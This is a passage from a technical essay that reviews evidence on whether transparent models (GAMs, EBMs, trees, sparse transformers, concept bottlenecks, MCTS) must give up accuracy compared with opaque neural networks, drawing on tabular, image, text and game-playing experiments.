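which is positive if the network is better. If the GAM is typically off by 10 units and the network by 9, the result is about 0.11. The results scattered around zero, with no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better on data sets with more rows and more columns, but this advantage shrank over the years.

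However, the networks in the review were small. Among the 35% of data sets for which the papers gave enough detail to count the network's parameters, the median was 21. A network that small is hardly a black box, and a GAM for the same table may well have more parameters. Half of the data sets with a reported number of rows had 1,400 or fewer, and the median number of columns was seven. The review is good evidence that ecologists and engineers gain little from a small network, but it doesn't show how GAMs compare with large ones.

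### Comparing transparent models with each other

How well a study can test the claimed gap between transparent and opaque models depends on how good its transparent models are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best transparent models on a large scale, testing nine regression methods on 137 real data sets and seven classification methods on 79. It tried up to 50 settings for each method and data set, for a total of more than 700,000 training runs.

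Billa and colleagues count all 16 entries as interpretable methods. Their experiment therefore gives a better estimate of err(T) but no information about err(O), so it can neither confirm nor refute the gap claim that err(T) > err(O). It can, however, show when a comparison has used a weak T.

Billa and colleagues compared regression methods by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. EBMs had the best average rank. Next came symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data), a GAM made from neural networks, and a linear model with added powers and products of the columns. Decision trees, nearest neighbours (which predict from the most similar training cases) and plain linear models ranked lowest, so using plain linear regression to represent all transparent models will tend to overstate the gap. When Billa and colleagues compared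 R² values instead of ranks, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. A short formula can evidently compete with the thousands of table entries in an EBM, although the formulas fell behind on larger data sets, probably because the symbolic regression program penalised length too heavily.

In classification, Billa and colleagues found almost no clear ranking of the models. EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was behind, while the others' results overlapped. They also trained a random forest to predict a data set's difficulty from properties such as its size and the overlap between its classes. It accounted for 64% of the variation in difficulty among the regression data sets but only 28% among the classification ones. Attempts to predict which of two classifiers would do better mostly failed, so an analyst has to try several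 transparent classifiers to find the best one for a given table.

Accuracy and readability can also conflict among transparent models. Adding powers and products of the input variables to a linear model made it more accurate but much longer. For decision trees, however, the main drawback of smaller models was computing time. GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time, produced much smaller trees than the standard method. They were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to compute.

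Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found that a trade-off between the two may exist among transparent models and fade among opaque ones. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. For most types of model, they trained small, large and tuned versions. They then placed all the versions on a single interpretability scale, ordered first by how hard each type is to interpret according to earlier literature, then by the number of parameters within each type.

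Among the interpretable models, the more opaque ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05. A plausible explanation is that bicycle traffic depends on a few curved relationships and combinations of factors, such as rain on a working day, which a simple linear model misses. A richer transparent model captures these, which may leave little room for a black box to improve the predictions.

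The difference between the two groups is less clear among tuned models alone, where the correlations are 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.2 for black boxes. The effect is also small. Among the interpretable models, each step along the scale raised R² by about 0.004. Obster and colleagues point out that the order of the model types is partly subjective and that the result may not carry over to other data. Still, theirs is one of the few direct tests of the ranking claim, because they placed every model on a transparency scale before they looked for a relationship with accuracy.

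### Boosted trees against neural networks

For many years, boosted trees usually beat neural networks on tabular data. DARPA's chart, which puts deep learning at the top for accuracy, was therefore wrong for this kind of data during those years.

Boosting builds trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. Suppose a flat sold for 340,000 and the first tree predicts 300,000. The second tree learns from this error of 40,000, along with the errors on all the other flats, and might add 10,000. The third learns from the errors that remain. The final prediction is the sum of several hundred trees' outputs, so boosted trees are opaque in the same way as a random forest. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they are nevertheless easier to interpret than deep neural networks, and generally more accurate on tabular data.

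Trees suit tables partly because each column has its own type and scale. A tree splits only on whether a value is above or below a threshold, so it is unaffected by whether income is in euros or thousands of euros, or by a few enormous incomes. A neural network multiplies and adds the columns, so it is sensitive to units and extreme values. In the results of Elhadri and colleagues, boosted trees beat the ordinary neural network on six of the seven data sets and trail it by 0.001 on the other.

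Researchers have since designed neural networks specifically for tables, and these predict almost as well as boosted trees. One of them, FT-Transformer, beats XGBoost on some of the data sets in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025). That paper also presents a variant that shows each column's effect and predicts about as well as its opaque counterpart. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares models on four collections of data sets. The boosted-tree program CatBoost is only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points ahead of the best neural network trained from scratch on each table.

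The long lead of boosted trees on tabular data counts as a failure of the ranking claim at the top of the chart, where the claim was made with the most confidence. It does little to help the case for transparent models, because one opaque model beat another.

### Tabular foundation models

The order changed again with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. TabPFN, the best known, learned from artificial tables generated by a program. An analyst gives the model the whole training table, including the answers, along with the new rows. The model then predicts the answers for the new rows without changing its weights, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

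In 2025, tabular foundation models had not clearly overtaken the alternatives. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) summarizes results from TabArena, a 2025 benchmark, and from TabPFN's developers. Boosted trees remained strong, combinations of different models performed best overall, and foundation models were especially competitive on smaller tables.

Eisenberg and colleagues report a clearer lead. They tested newer foundation models, including TabICLv2 and the second version of TabPFN, on 386 classification tasks from four collections. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models. Eisenberg and colleagues proposed TICL³ themselves.

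| Model | CC-18 (69 data sets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 84.6% | 86.2% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

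The EBM is almost level with CatBoost on two of the collections and behind it by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, or by about 3.5 points if every task counts equally. The EBM also trails both models on regression. On 119 data sets, with errors measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the average error is 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM. The EBM's error is about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

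These results are the best support so far for the claim of a gap on tabular data. A comparison that stopped at boosted trees, as most did before 2025, would have found a much smaller gap or none. The most accurate models on tables are now large neural networks, consistent with the DARPA chart, but they first need extensive training on other tables.

Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training table to 1,600 rows, which probably favours the foundation models, since they had already done well on small tables. Larger tables give models trained from scratch more to learn from. AIMultiple, a firm of industry analysts, at first found XGBoost slightly ahead on large numerical tables. It reports that in a later version of the test, three newer foundation models reached an average AUC of 99.6% on such tables, against 97.0% for XGBoost. A company's own test is weaker evidence than a research paper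 that fully describes its methods, but it suggests that foundation models' advantage is no longer confined to small tables.

A foundation model may perform better because it has learned from its training what tables tend to look like, so it needs fewer rows to find the pattern in a new one. Its advantage could then lie mainly in lower estimation error rather than lower approximation error. The pattern may be simple enough for a transparent model to represent, even if that model could not have found it unaided. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which columns a GAM should combine.

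TICL³ extends this idea. It first fits one linear model for the whole table to TabICLv2's predictions for the training rows. For each new row, it then finds the 400 training rows whose internal representations in TabICLv2 are most similar to that of the new row, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. The sum of the two models is a linear formula for that row. TICL³ trails TabICLv2 by only 1.1 points on average and beats CatBoost on 266 of the 386 tasks.

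TICL³ narrows the gap only for readers who ask to see the last step and not the whole process. They can check the final formula with a pocket calculator, but they cannot check how it was produced. On ten data sets that Eisenberg and colleagues examined more closely, the shared linear model alone reaches 76.1% accuracy. The correction for each row raises this to 89.9%, but it depends on which similar rows an opaque network chooses. The researchers acknowledge that a column with a weight of zero may still have influenced that choice. In a faster variant, which mixes formulas prepared in advance, all the weights for the predicted class are zero for 43.8% of the real cases. The formula is then simple but does not explain why two cases get different predictions.

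### How data sets, tuning and metrics affect the result

The gap between two models can vary widely from one collection of data sets to another. The EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.5 points on TabArena-Lite and by 5.1 on TALENT. The makers of each collection also choose what to leave out. Billa and colleagues removed synthetic data sets from theirs because many came from exact physical equations, which would have given symbolic regression an unfair advantage. They also dropped classification tasks with more than two classes. Elhadri and colleagues found large gaps between logistic regression and boosted trees on all three of their tasks with more than two classes, so excluding such tasks may make linear models look better.

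An average rank can hide a large loss on a single data set. Suppose a transparent model is 0.1 points more accurate than a black box on nine data sets and 20 points less accurate on the tenth. Its average rank is 1.1, against 1.9 for the black box, so a report of ranks alone would make it look clearly better, even though its average accuracy is 1.9 points lower.

Settings can also reverse a ranking. The developers of the neural GAM in Billa and colleagues' test had earlier found that it could beat EBMs, especially on small data sets. Billa and colleagues got the opposite result, and attribute the difference to the developers' use of a setting that kept the EBM from combining columns. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another new transparent model, restricts the EBM in the same way. So does *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), a comparison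 on 55 data sets, which cites computing time as the reason and warns that the restriction may understate what EBMs can do. Treating the EBM's scores in these tests as the best that a transparent model can achieve would overstate the gap.

Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable, since deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. This limit is fair in a test of transparent trees, but it partly explains why trees ranked low in the results.

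The choice of metric can affect a comparison as much as the settings do. On the forest cover data, XNNTab has an accuracy of 96.8% but a macro F1 of only 0.878. Two of the seven forest types make up most of the rows, so a model can have high accuracy and still do poorly on the rare types. Elhadri and colleagues describe XNNTab's accuracy as comparable to that of most specialised neural networks, but its macro F1 is 0.064 below that of boosted trees.

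Doohan and colleagues counted over 80 metrics in the papers they reviewed. Even with a single metric, the size of a gap depends on whether it is measured as a difference in scores or a ratio of errors. If a GAM has an AUC of 0.98 and a network 0.99, the difference is 0.01, but the GAM puts twice as many pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order. If the AUCs are 0.70 and 0.71, the difference is the same, but the GAM misorders only about 3% more pairs.

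## Experiments on images and text

The performance gap between transparent and opaque models is usually much larger on images and text than on tables, whose columns already have meaning. The common explanation is that a neural network learns features from the raw inputs, while a linear model or a tree has to use the pixels or words as they are. The experiments largely support this, but they also show that good features don't require an opaque model.

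### Why a single pixel says so little

In an invented task, a model has to tell whether a bar of three white pixels in an otherwise black 28 by 28 picture is horizontal or vertical. Half the pictures have a horizontal bar and half a vertical one. The bar can be anywhere, and if it runs off one edge, it continues at the opposite edge. Any given pixel is white in 3 of the 784 possible horizontal pictures and in 3 of the 784 vertical ones, so on its own it gives no information about the bar's direction. Linear regression therefore gives every pixel a weight of zero, and a decision tree gains nothing from its first test, whichever pixel it checks. A tree can still solve the task by searching for the bar. But if every pixel it tests is black, it can't stop until it has ruled out either all the horizontal bars or all the vertical ones, which takes at least 280 tests, ten for each row or ten for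 each column.

A convolutional neural network slides a small set of weights across the picture and computes the same sum at every position. With 1 for white and 0 for black, a single unit is enough here:

h = max(0, left + middle + right − 2).

The function h equals 1 if three horizontally adjacent pixels are all white, and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all positions is 1 for a horizontal bar and 0 for a vertical one.

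This unit is easy to understand. If an analyst adds the sum as a column, a tree solves the task with one split. So the task requires only a feature that combines neighbouring pixels and works wherever the bar is, not an opaque model. Recognising a cat takes many such features. Nobody knows how to write most of them down, but networks learn them from examples.

Transparent models also become less transparent when their inputs are raw pixels. *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023) applies rule learning to both blood tests and images. One of its rules for Covid requires two enzyme levels to lie in certain ranges, and a doctor could question either condition. The rules for images require certain pixels to be black or white. These rules are short and exact, but a pixel has no meaning on its own, so they are not decomposable in Lipton's sense.

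### Accuracy on clothes, digits and photographs

Fashion-MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as shirts and sneakers, in the same format as the MNIST digits. CIFAR-10 is harder and consists of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The figures below come from several sources, so differences of a point or so mean little. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the linear results come from *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025), the single-tree results from *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), and the random forest results from *Oracle-MNIST* (2022). The best network results are those cited in the paper on rule learning. All the CIFAR-10 figures come from *Deep Forest* (2017).

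| Model | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 92.0% | 85.2% | 37.3% |
| Single decision tree | 88.6% | 79.8% | – |
| Random forest | 97.1% | 87.3% | 50.2% |
| Plain neural network | – | – | 42.2% |
| Best network listed | 99.9% | 96.9% | 93.6% |

The linear model trails the best network by 8 percentage points on digits, 12 on clothes and 56 on photographs. A likely reason is that the digits are centred and scaled to the same size, which gives each pixel a rough meaning. For example, a white pixel in the middle is evidence against a zero. In a photograph, a cat may be black or white and may sit on the left or the right, so no single pixel is evidence for or against a cat. The figures for the photographs (CIFAR-10) are out of date, as networks trained on larger collections have since passed 99%.

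The plain neural network is as opaque as a convolutional one, yet it is less accurate than the random forest and only 5 points ahead of the linear model. It receives the picture as one long list of numbers. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) explains that such a network has to learn edges and textures without any built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, while a convolutional network has that information in its design. The small convolutional network in the same paper reaches close to 75% accuracy after ten passes through the training data. Better training can raise a plain network's accuracy well above 42%, but the comparison is still evidence against the idea that opacity in itself makes a model more accurate.

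Trees also improve when they can learn features. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) put convolutional filters into the nodes of a single tree. On CIFAR-10, this tree did significantly better than a random forest, which reached 43.0% in the same test, but still did far worse than deep networks.

### Word counts and language models

A single word is more informative than a single pixel, so a transparent model can do well on some text tasks. Most columns of the spam data in the previous section are word frequencies, and logistic regression came fairly close to boosted trees there.

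A linear model that uses word counts fails when meaning depends on combinations of words. For example, it can't give positive scores to the reviews "good" and "not bad" and negative scores to "bad" and "not good". The first two reviews together contain the same words as the last two, so the two pairs must have the same total score, but one total would have to be positive and the other negative. Adding a column for each pair of neighbouring words solves the problem. This is the idea behind n-grams, which are sequences of n words.

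An n-gram language model predicts the next word from counts. For n = 5,

P(next word | last four words) = count of all five words together / count of the first four.

A reader can check any prediction from a table of word sequences against the training text. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and most sensible ones never occur in any collection. The table is usually supplemented with shorter sequences for these cases. Even so, entries about cats sleeping on sofas don't help with predictions about kittens, because "cat" and "kitten" are unrelated entries. A neural language model learns a list of numbers for each word. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so what the model learns about cats carries over to kittens.

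Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always divides its probability equally among 100 words has a perplexity of 100. In 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and four colleagues at Google published a comparison on a collection of news text with about 800 million words. A 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6, and their best single neural network had 30.0, so the network gave the right word about 2.25 times as much probability on average. In this case the transparent model, the 5-gram, did worse even though it had more parameters in which to store what it learned (1.76 billion against 1.04 billion).

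The gap has grown enormously since then, although n-gram models have also improved. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, a model that finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in a collection of trillions of words and checks what followed it there. It predicted the next word or word piece correctly 47% of the time, and it can show the passages behind each prediction. Adding its predictions to those of large neural models lowered their perplexity, so the neural models had missed some patterns that counting can find. But a model of this kind is of little use when a text is unlike anything in the collection.

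### A soft tree distilled from a network

A decision tree may do badly on images because no tree of its size can do well, or because training failed to find one that does. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, reported an experiment at Google Brain that partly separates these explanations.

Their soft decision tree doesn't ask about one pixel at a time. Each inner node has a weight for every pixel, and sends the picture x to the right with probability

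p(x) = σ(w·x + b),

where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the picture is most likely to reach. Gradient descent adjusts all the nodes together, whereas CART picks one question after another and never goes back.

Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree of depth eight on the MNIST labels, and it reached at most 94.45% accuracy. A convolutional network reached 99.21%. When they trained a soft tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions, it reached 96.76%. The predictions are more informative than the labels. For a sloppy 3, the label is just "3", while the network might give 70% to "3" and 25% to "8", so the tree also learns that the image resembles an 8.

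| Model | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, trained directly | 94.45% | 5.55% |
| Soft tree, distilled from the network | 96.76% | 3.24% |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | 0.79% |

The distilled tree shows that soft trees can represent a function with an error of 3.24%, so at least 2.31 points of the directly trained tree's error come from training rather than the model class. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The cause of the other 2.45 points, between the distilled tree and the network, is less clear. Perhaps no soft tree of this size does better, or perhaps distillation failed to find one that does.

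Frosst and Hinton blame the shortage of data in the lower part of the tree. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures and a tree of depth eight has 256 leaves, so the average leaf gets about 234 pictures. With so few, the nodes just above the leaves fit chance patterns in the sample. In a network, every picture helps to train the same features.

To explain a prediction, one looks at the eight filters on its path, each of which can be displayed as a picture. In a smaller tree, one node near the bottom separates 3 from 8 by detecting the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. But a tree of depth eight has 255 filters with about 200,000 weights in total, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A blurry filter is also harder to put into words than a question about someone's age.

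Distillation removed about 42% of the tree's errors on MNIST, but a much smaller share on the other two data sets. It raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% in predicting the outcome of Connect4 games from board positions. Accuracy on a table of measurements of printed letters rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the teacher networks' 95.9%. Breiman's ordinary CART tree reached 87.6% without distillation on what appears to be the same letter data. His tree could grow deeper than the nine levels allowed here, so the 81.0% does not measure what trees in general can do.

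Some theoretical work also addresses why a network can help to find a decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a tree from a network faster than any known method can learn one from data. It assumes that the network's internal values linearly encode whether an input meets the conditions along each path of the tree. Where this assumption holds, the opaque model is a useful step towards a transparent one.

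### Prototypes and concepts

Other researchers have kept the network and changed its last steps so that a person can follow them. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in 2018 and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of patches. The model compares each patch with about ten prototypes per species, all patches from training photographs, and adds up the weighted similarities. Its explanations take the form "this head looks like that head of a cardinal".

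ProtoPNet reached about 80% accuracy. Compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, it ranged from 3 points better to 3.5 points worse, depending on which network it was built on. The best reported result for these birds at the time was 89%. The apparent loss of accuracy from using prototypes is therefore either about zero or about nine points, depending on the comparison. The prototypes' transparency is also limited, because the network computes similarity from its own internal values. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise or image compression too slight for people to notice can change which patches count as similar.

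A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction only from named quantities that it first estimates from the input. In the version that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2020, a network estimates 112 attributes of a bird from a photo, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second, simple model predicts the species from these estimates. A user who sees that the wing colour is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction. The model was 80.1% accurate when its two parts were trained together and about 76% accurate when they were trained separately, against 82.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training lets the estimates carry extra information, so a value of 0.63 for "black wing" can help to tell two species apart for reasons that have nothing to do with wings. This raises accuracy but makes the names less reliable. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model predicted the severity of arthritis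 slightly better than the ordinary network, perhaps because radiologists had already worked out which features matter.

Researchers have also built similar models for language, such as the concept bottleneck large language models that Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented in 2025. For text classification, another language model proposes the concepts, such as "complains about slow service", and a program scores every training text on each of them, so nobody has to label anything by hand. On standard collections of reviews and news, the resulting classifiers scored within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuned networks. For the harder task of generating text, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. This language model has 8 billion weights and passes its predictions through tens of thousands of named concepts, a larger set of concepts that it learned without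 names, and a remainder. The company says the model has about 90% of the capability of comparable models. The unnamed part makes it hard to say how much of that performance is transparent.

In all these designs, the readable part takes its input from an opaque one. A reader can see that the model chose "cardinal" because it found a red crest, but not how it found the crest.

### Forcing most weights to zero

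In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers called channels for each token. Attention layers copy values from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers in between compute neurons from a single token's channels. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every neuron is connected to every channel, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

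After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest magnitude in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of weights kept shrinks steadily over roughly the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. They also limited the share of neurons and channels active at once to about one in four. A table that predicts the next token from the current one alone stays dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. This table is an n-gram model with n = 2. It is simple to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens tend to follow each other.

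To measure transparency, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, for instance whether a string that opened with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still does the job:

1. They attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a place where a layer reads or writes a channel.
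2. A node that is off stays frozen at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input.
3. Training adjusts the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible, up to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. They count the remaining connections, called edges, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, so that one enormous circuit doesn't dominate the result.

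The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal loss on the training text. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in an early layer is active after any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, and the model writes a double mark if that value is positive.

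A different circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Longer text dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close only one bracket. It did, and the same method also worked on dense models of similar ability. I find this more convincing than the count of edges, because researchers who had misunderstood the circuit would have been unlikely to predict the mistake. But they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

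### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Unlike the trade-off in DARPA's chart, this one was measured on both axes. Gao and colleagues also found that widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both its predictions and its transparency. A wider network has more possible places for its connections and fewer connections per neuron. The trade-off between capability and transparency therefore improves as models grow.

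Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, and hope for a readable model at the level of GPT-3.

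Whether this amounts to a gap depends on whether the models are compared at equal accuracy or on an equal budget. At equal accuracy, the sparse model is more transparent, so these experiments don't support the necessity claim. On an equal budget, the dense model performs much better, and most developers will make this comparison because budgets are always limited.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and nobody seems to have solved this problem since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists it as open. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on sparse models with about 416 million weights, trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, so at least about 42 million are nonzero, a far larger share than one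 in 1,000.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a cheaper kind of sparsity on a small scale. They left the weights alone but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, in a language model trained on children's stories. To test a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the passages that activate it most strongly, and then use that description to guess which of 20 new passages activate it too. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where coin tosses would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one. Over 35 models, the loss roughly followed

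loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the layers relative to the number of channels and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The models have only five layers, so it is a long way from here to a model that writes software.

### Whether the circuits are real

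A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily what the network uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiments on short stories in English. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A network would have no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about ten nodes.

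Another test used sentences with two people, where the model has to pick "him" or "her" for the first one. The search only saw sentences with one man and one woman, on which the full model was right 89% of the time. The full model was still right 81% of the time on sentences with two men or two women, but many of the circuits got nearly all of these wrong. Presumably they picked the opposite of the second person's gender, which the full model can't have been doing. Drori set the unused nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller circuits but may also make them less faithful. As Drori says, the fault lies in the search for circuits and not necessarily in sparse training. But the failure shows that the 16-fold reduction measures how little of the network is enough for a task, which can differ from how simply the network performs it.

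Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied what single weights do, rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time and noted where in a large body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing these places, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, about 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense models. Sparse training evidently makes weights easier to interpret, though most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

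### Would a transparent vision model be huge?

People on internet forums have argued for years that all such efforts must disappoint, at least for vision. The obvious transparent model of a photograph would describe how the picture came about, including which objects exist, their poses, where the light comes from, how surfaces reflect it and what the camera does to it. Such a model would have a vast number of parameters, and inferring the objects from a picture would be very slow. Computer vision researchers spent decades on simplified versions, but convolutional networks performed much better. These networks seem to rely on shortcuts such as distinctive textures. Proponents of the argument conclude that perhaps any model that performs as well has to be a huge collection of such shortcuts.

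Later evidence largely supports the claim about tricks. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a network that looks at patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the evidence from each, ignoring where the patches are. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the right answer was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, against about 93% for a standard network of similar design. Local clues were therefore enough to achieve most of the standard network's accuracy, even without information about their arrangement. Because BagNet only adds the evidence from the patches, a user can see exactly how much each one contributed, though not how the network arrived at that amount.

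But a huge collection of tricks could still be decomposable, like an encyclopedia, if each trick had a name and a clear effect. So the argument rules out, at most, a transparent vision model that fits on Rudin's index card. Researchers working on sparse networks are testing whether a model could be readable in parts, but so far on tasks much easier than vision. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply.

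The forum argument is strongest on speed. The model of light and cameras would be slow because it has to compute every cause, and the sparse transformers are slow because they keep their connections separate. In both cases a readable version may well exist, but running it takes far more computation than running the opaque one.

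## Game-playing programs: tree search and learned evaluation

A program that contained only the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, could in principle play perfectly by following every continuation to the end of the game and working back from the results. This method is easy to understand, but chess has far too many positions for a computer to finish the search. Real programs therefore stop early and estimate how promising a position is. The search is still fairly easy to follow, but the estimates now mostly come from neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Engineers can remove or replace either part and measure the change in playing strength, so game programs are useful for studying what an opaque model adds.

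### How Monte Carlo tree search works

MCTS estimates the value of a move from many sample continuations of the game. The program keeps a tree that starts at the current position and has a branch for every move tried so far. For each move, it stores the number of visits and the average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. It then repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, picking one move after another by a fixed rule, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
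2. Expansion: it adds that move and the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation: from there it plays quick moves for both sides, in the simplest version random ones, until the game ends.
4. Backing up: it goes back along the path, adds one visit to every move on it and updates the averages, counting the result from the point of view of the player who made each move.

Researchers also call one round of all four steps a simulation. The usual selection rule is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It picks the move with the highest value of

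Q + c·√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average result of the move, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant that sets how strongly the rule favours moves with few visits. Suppose that N = 100, c = 1 and the position has three moves:

| Visits | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

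The program tries the third move next, although it has the worst results so far, because ten games provide little evidence. If the next four simulations through this move all end in losses, its score falls to 0.86 and the program turns to the second move. While a move goes unvisited, its bonus grows slowly with ln N, so the search eventually returns to every move. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, in this case the first. The average alone would be a worse guide, since a move whose only simulation was a lucky win has an average of 1.

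### What a person can read in a search

The selection rule fits on one line, and every part of the tree has a meaning. A node is a board position, and an average of 0.55 means that the program won 55% of the games it sampled through that move. In Lipton's terms, plain MCTS is decomposable but not simulatable. The Go program AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move during training, in about 0.4 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each simulation would need almost four and a half hours to check a single move.

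The search tree contains few of the reasons that players give each other, such as an exposed king. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, try to draw more explanation from the tree by using extra statistics that many programs already collect to improve their search. These statistics require no knowledge of the specific game, so the method works in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games.

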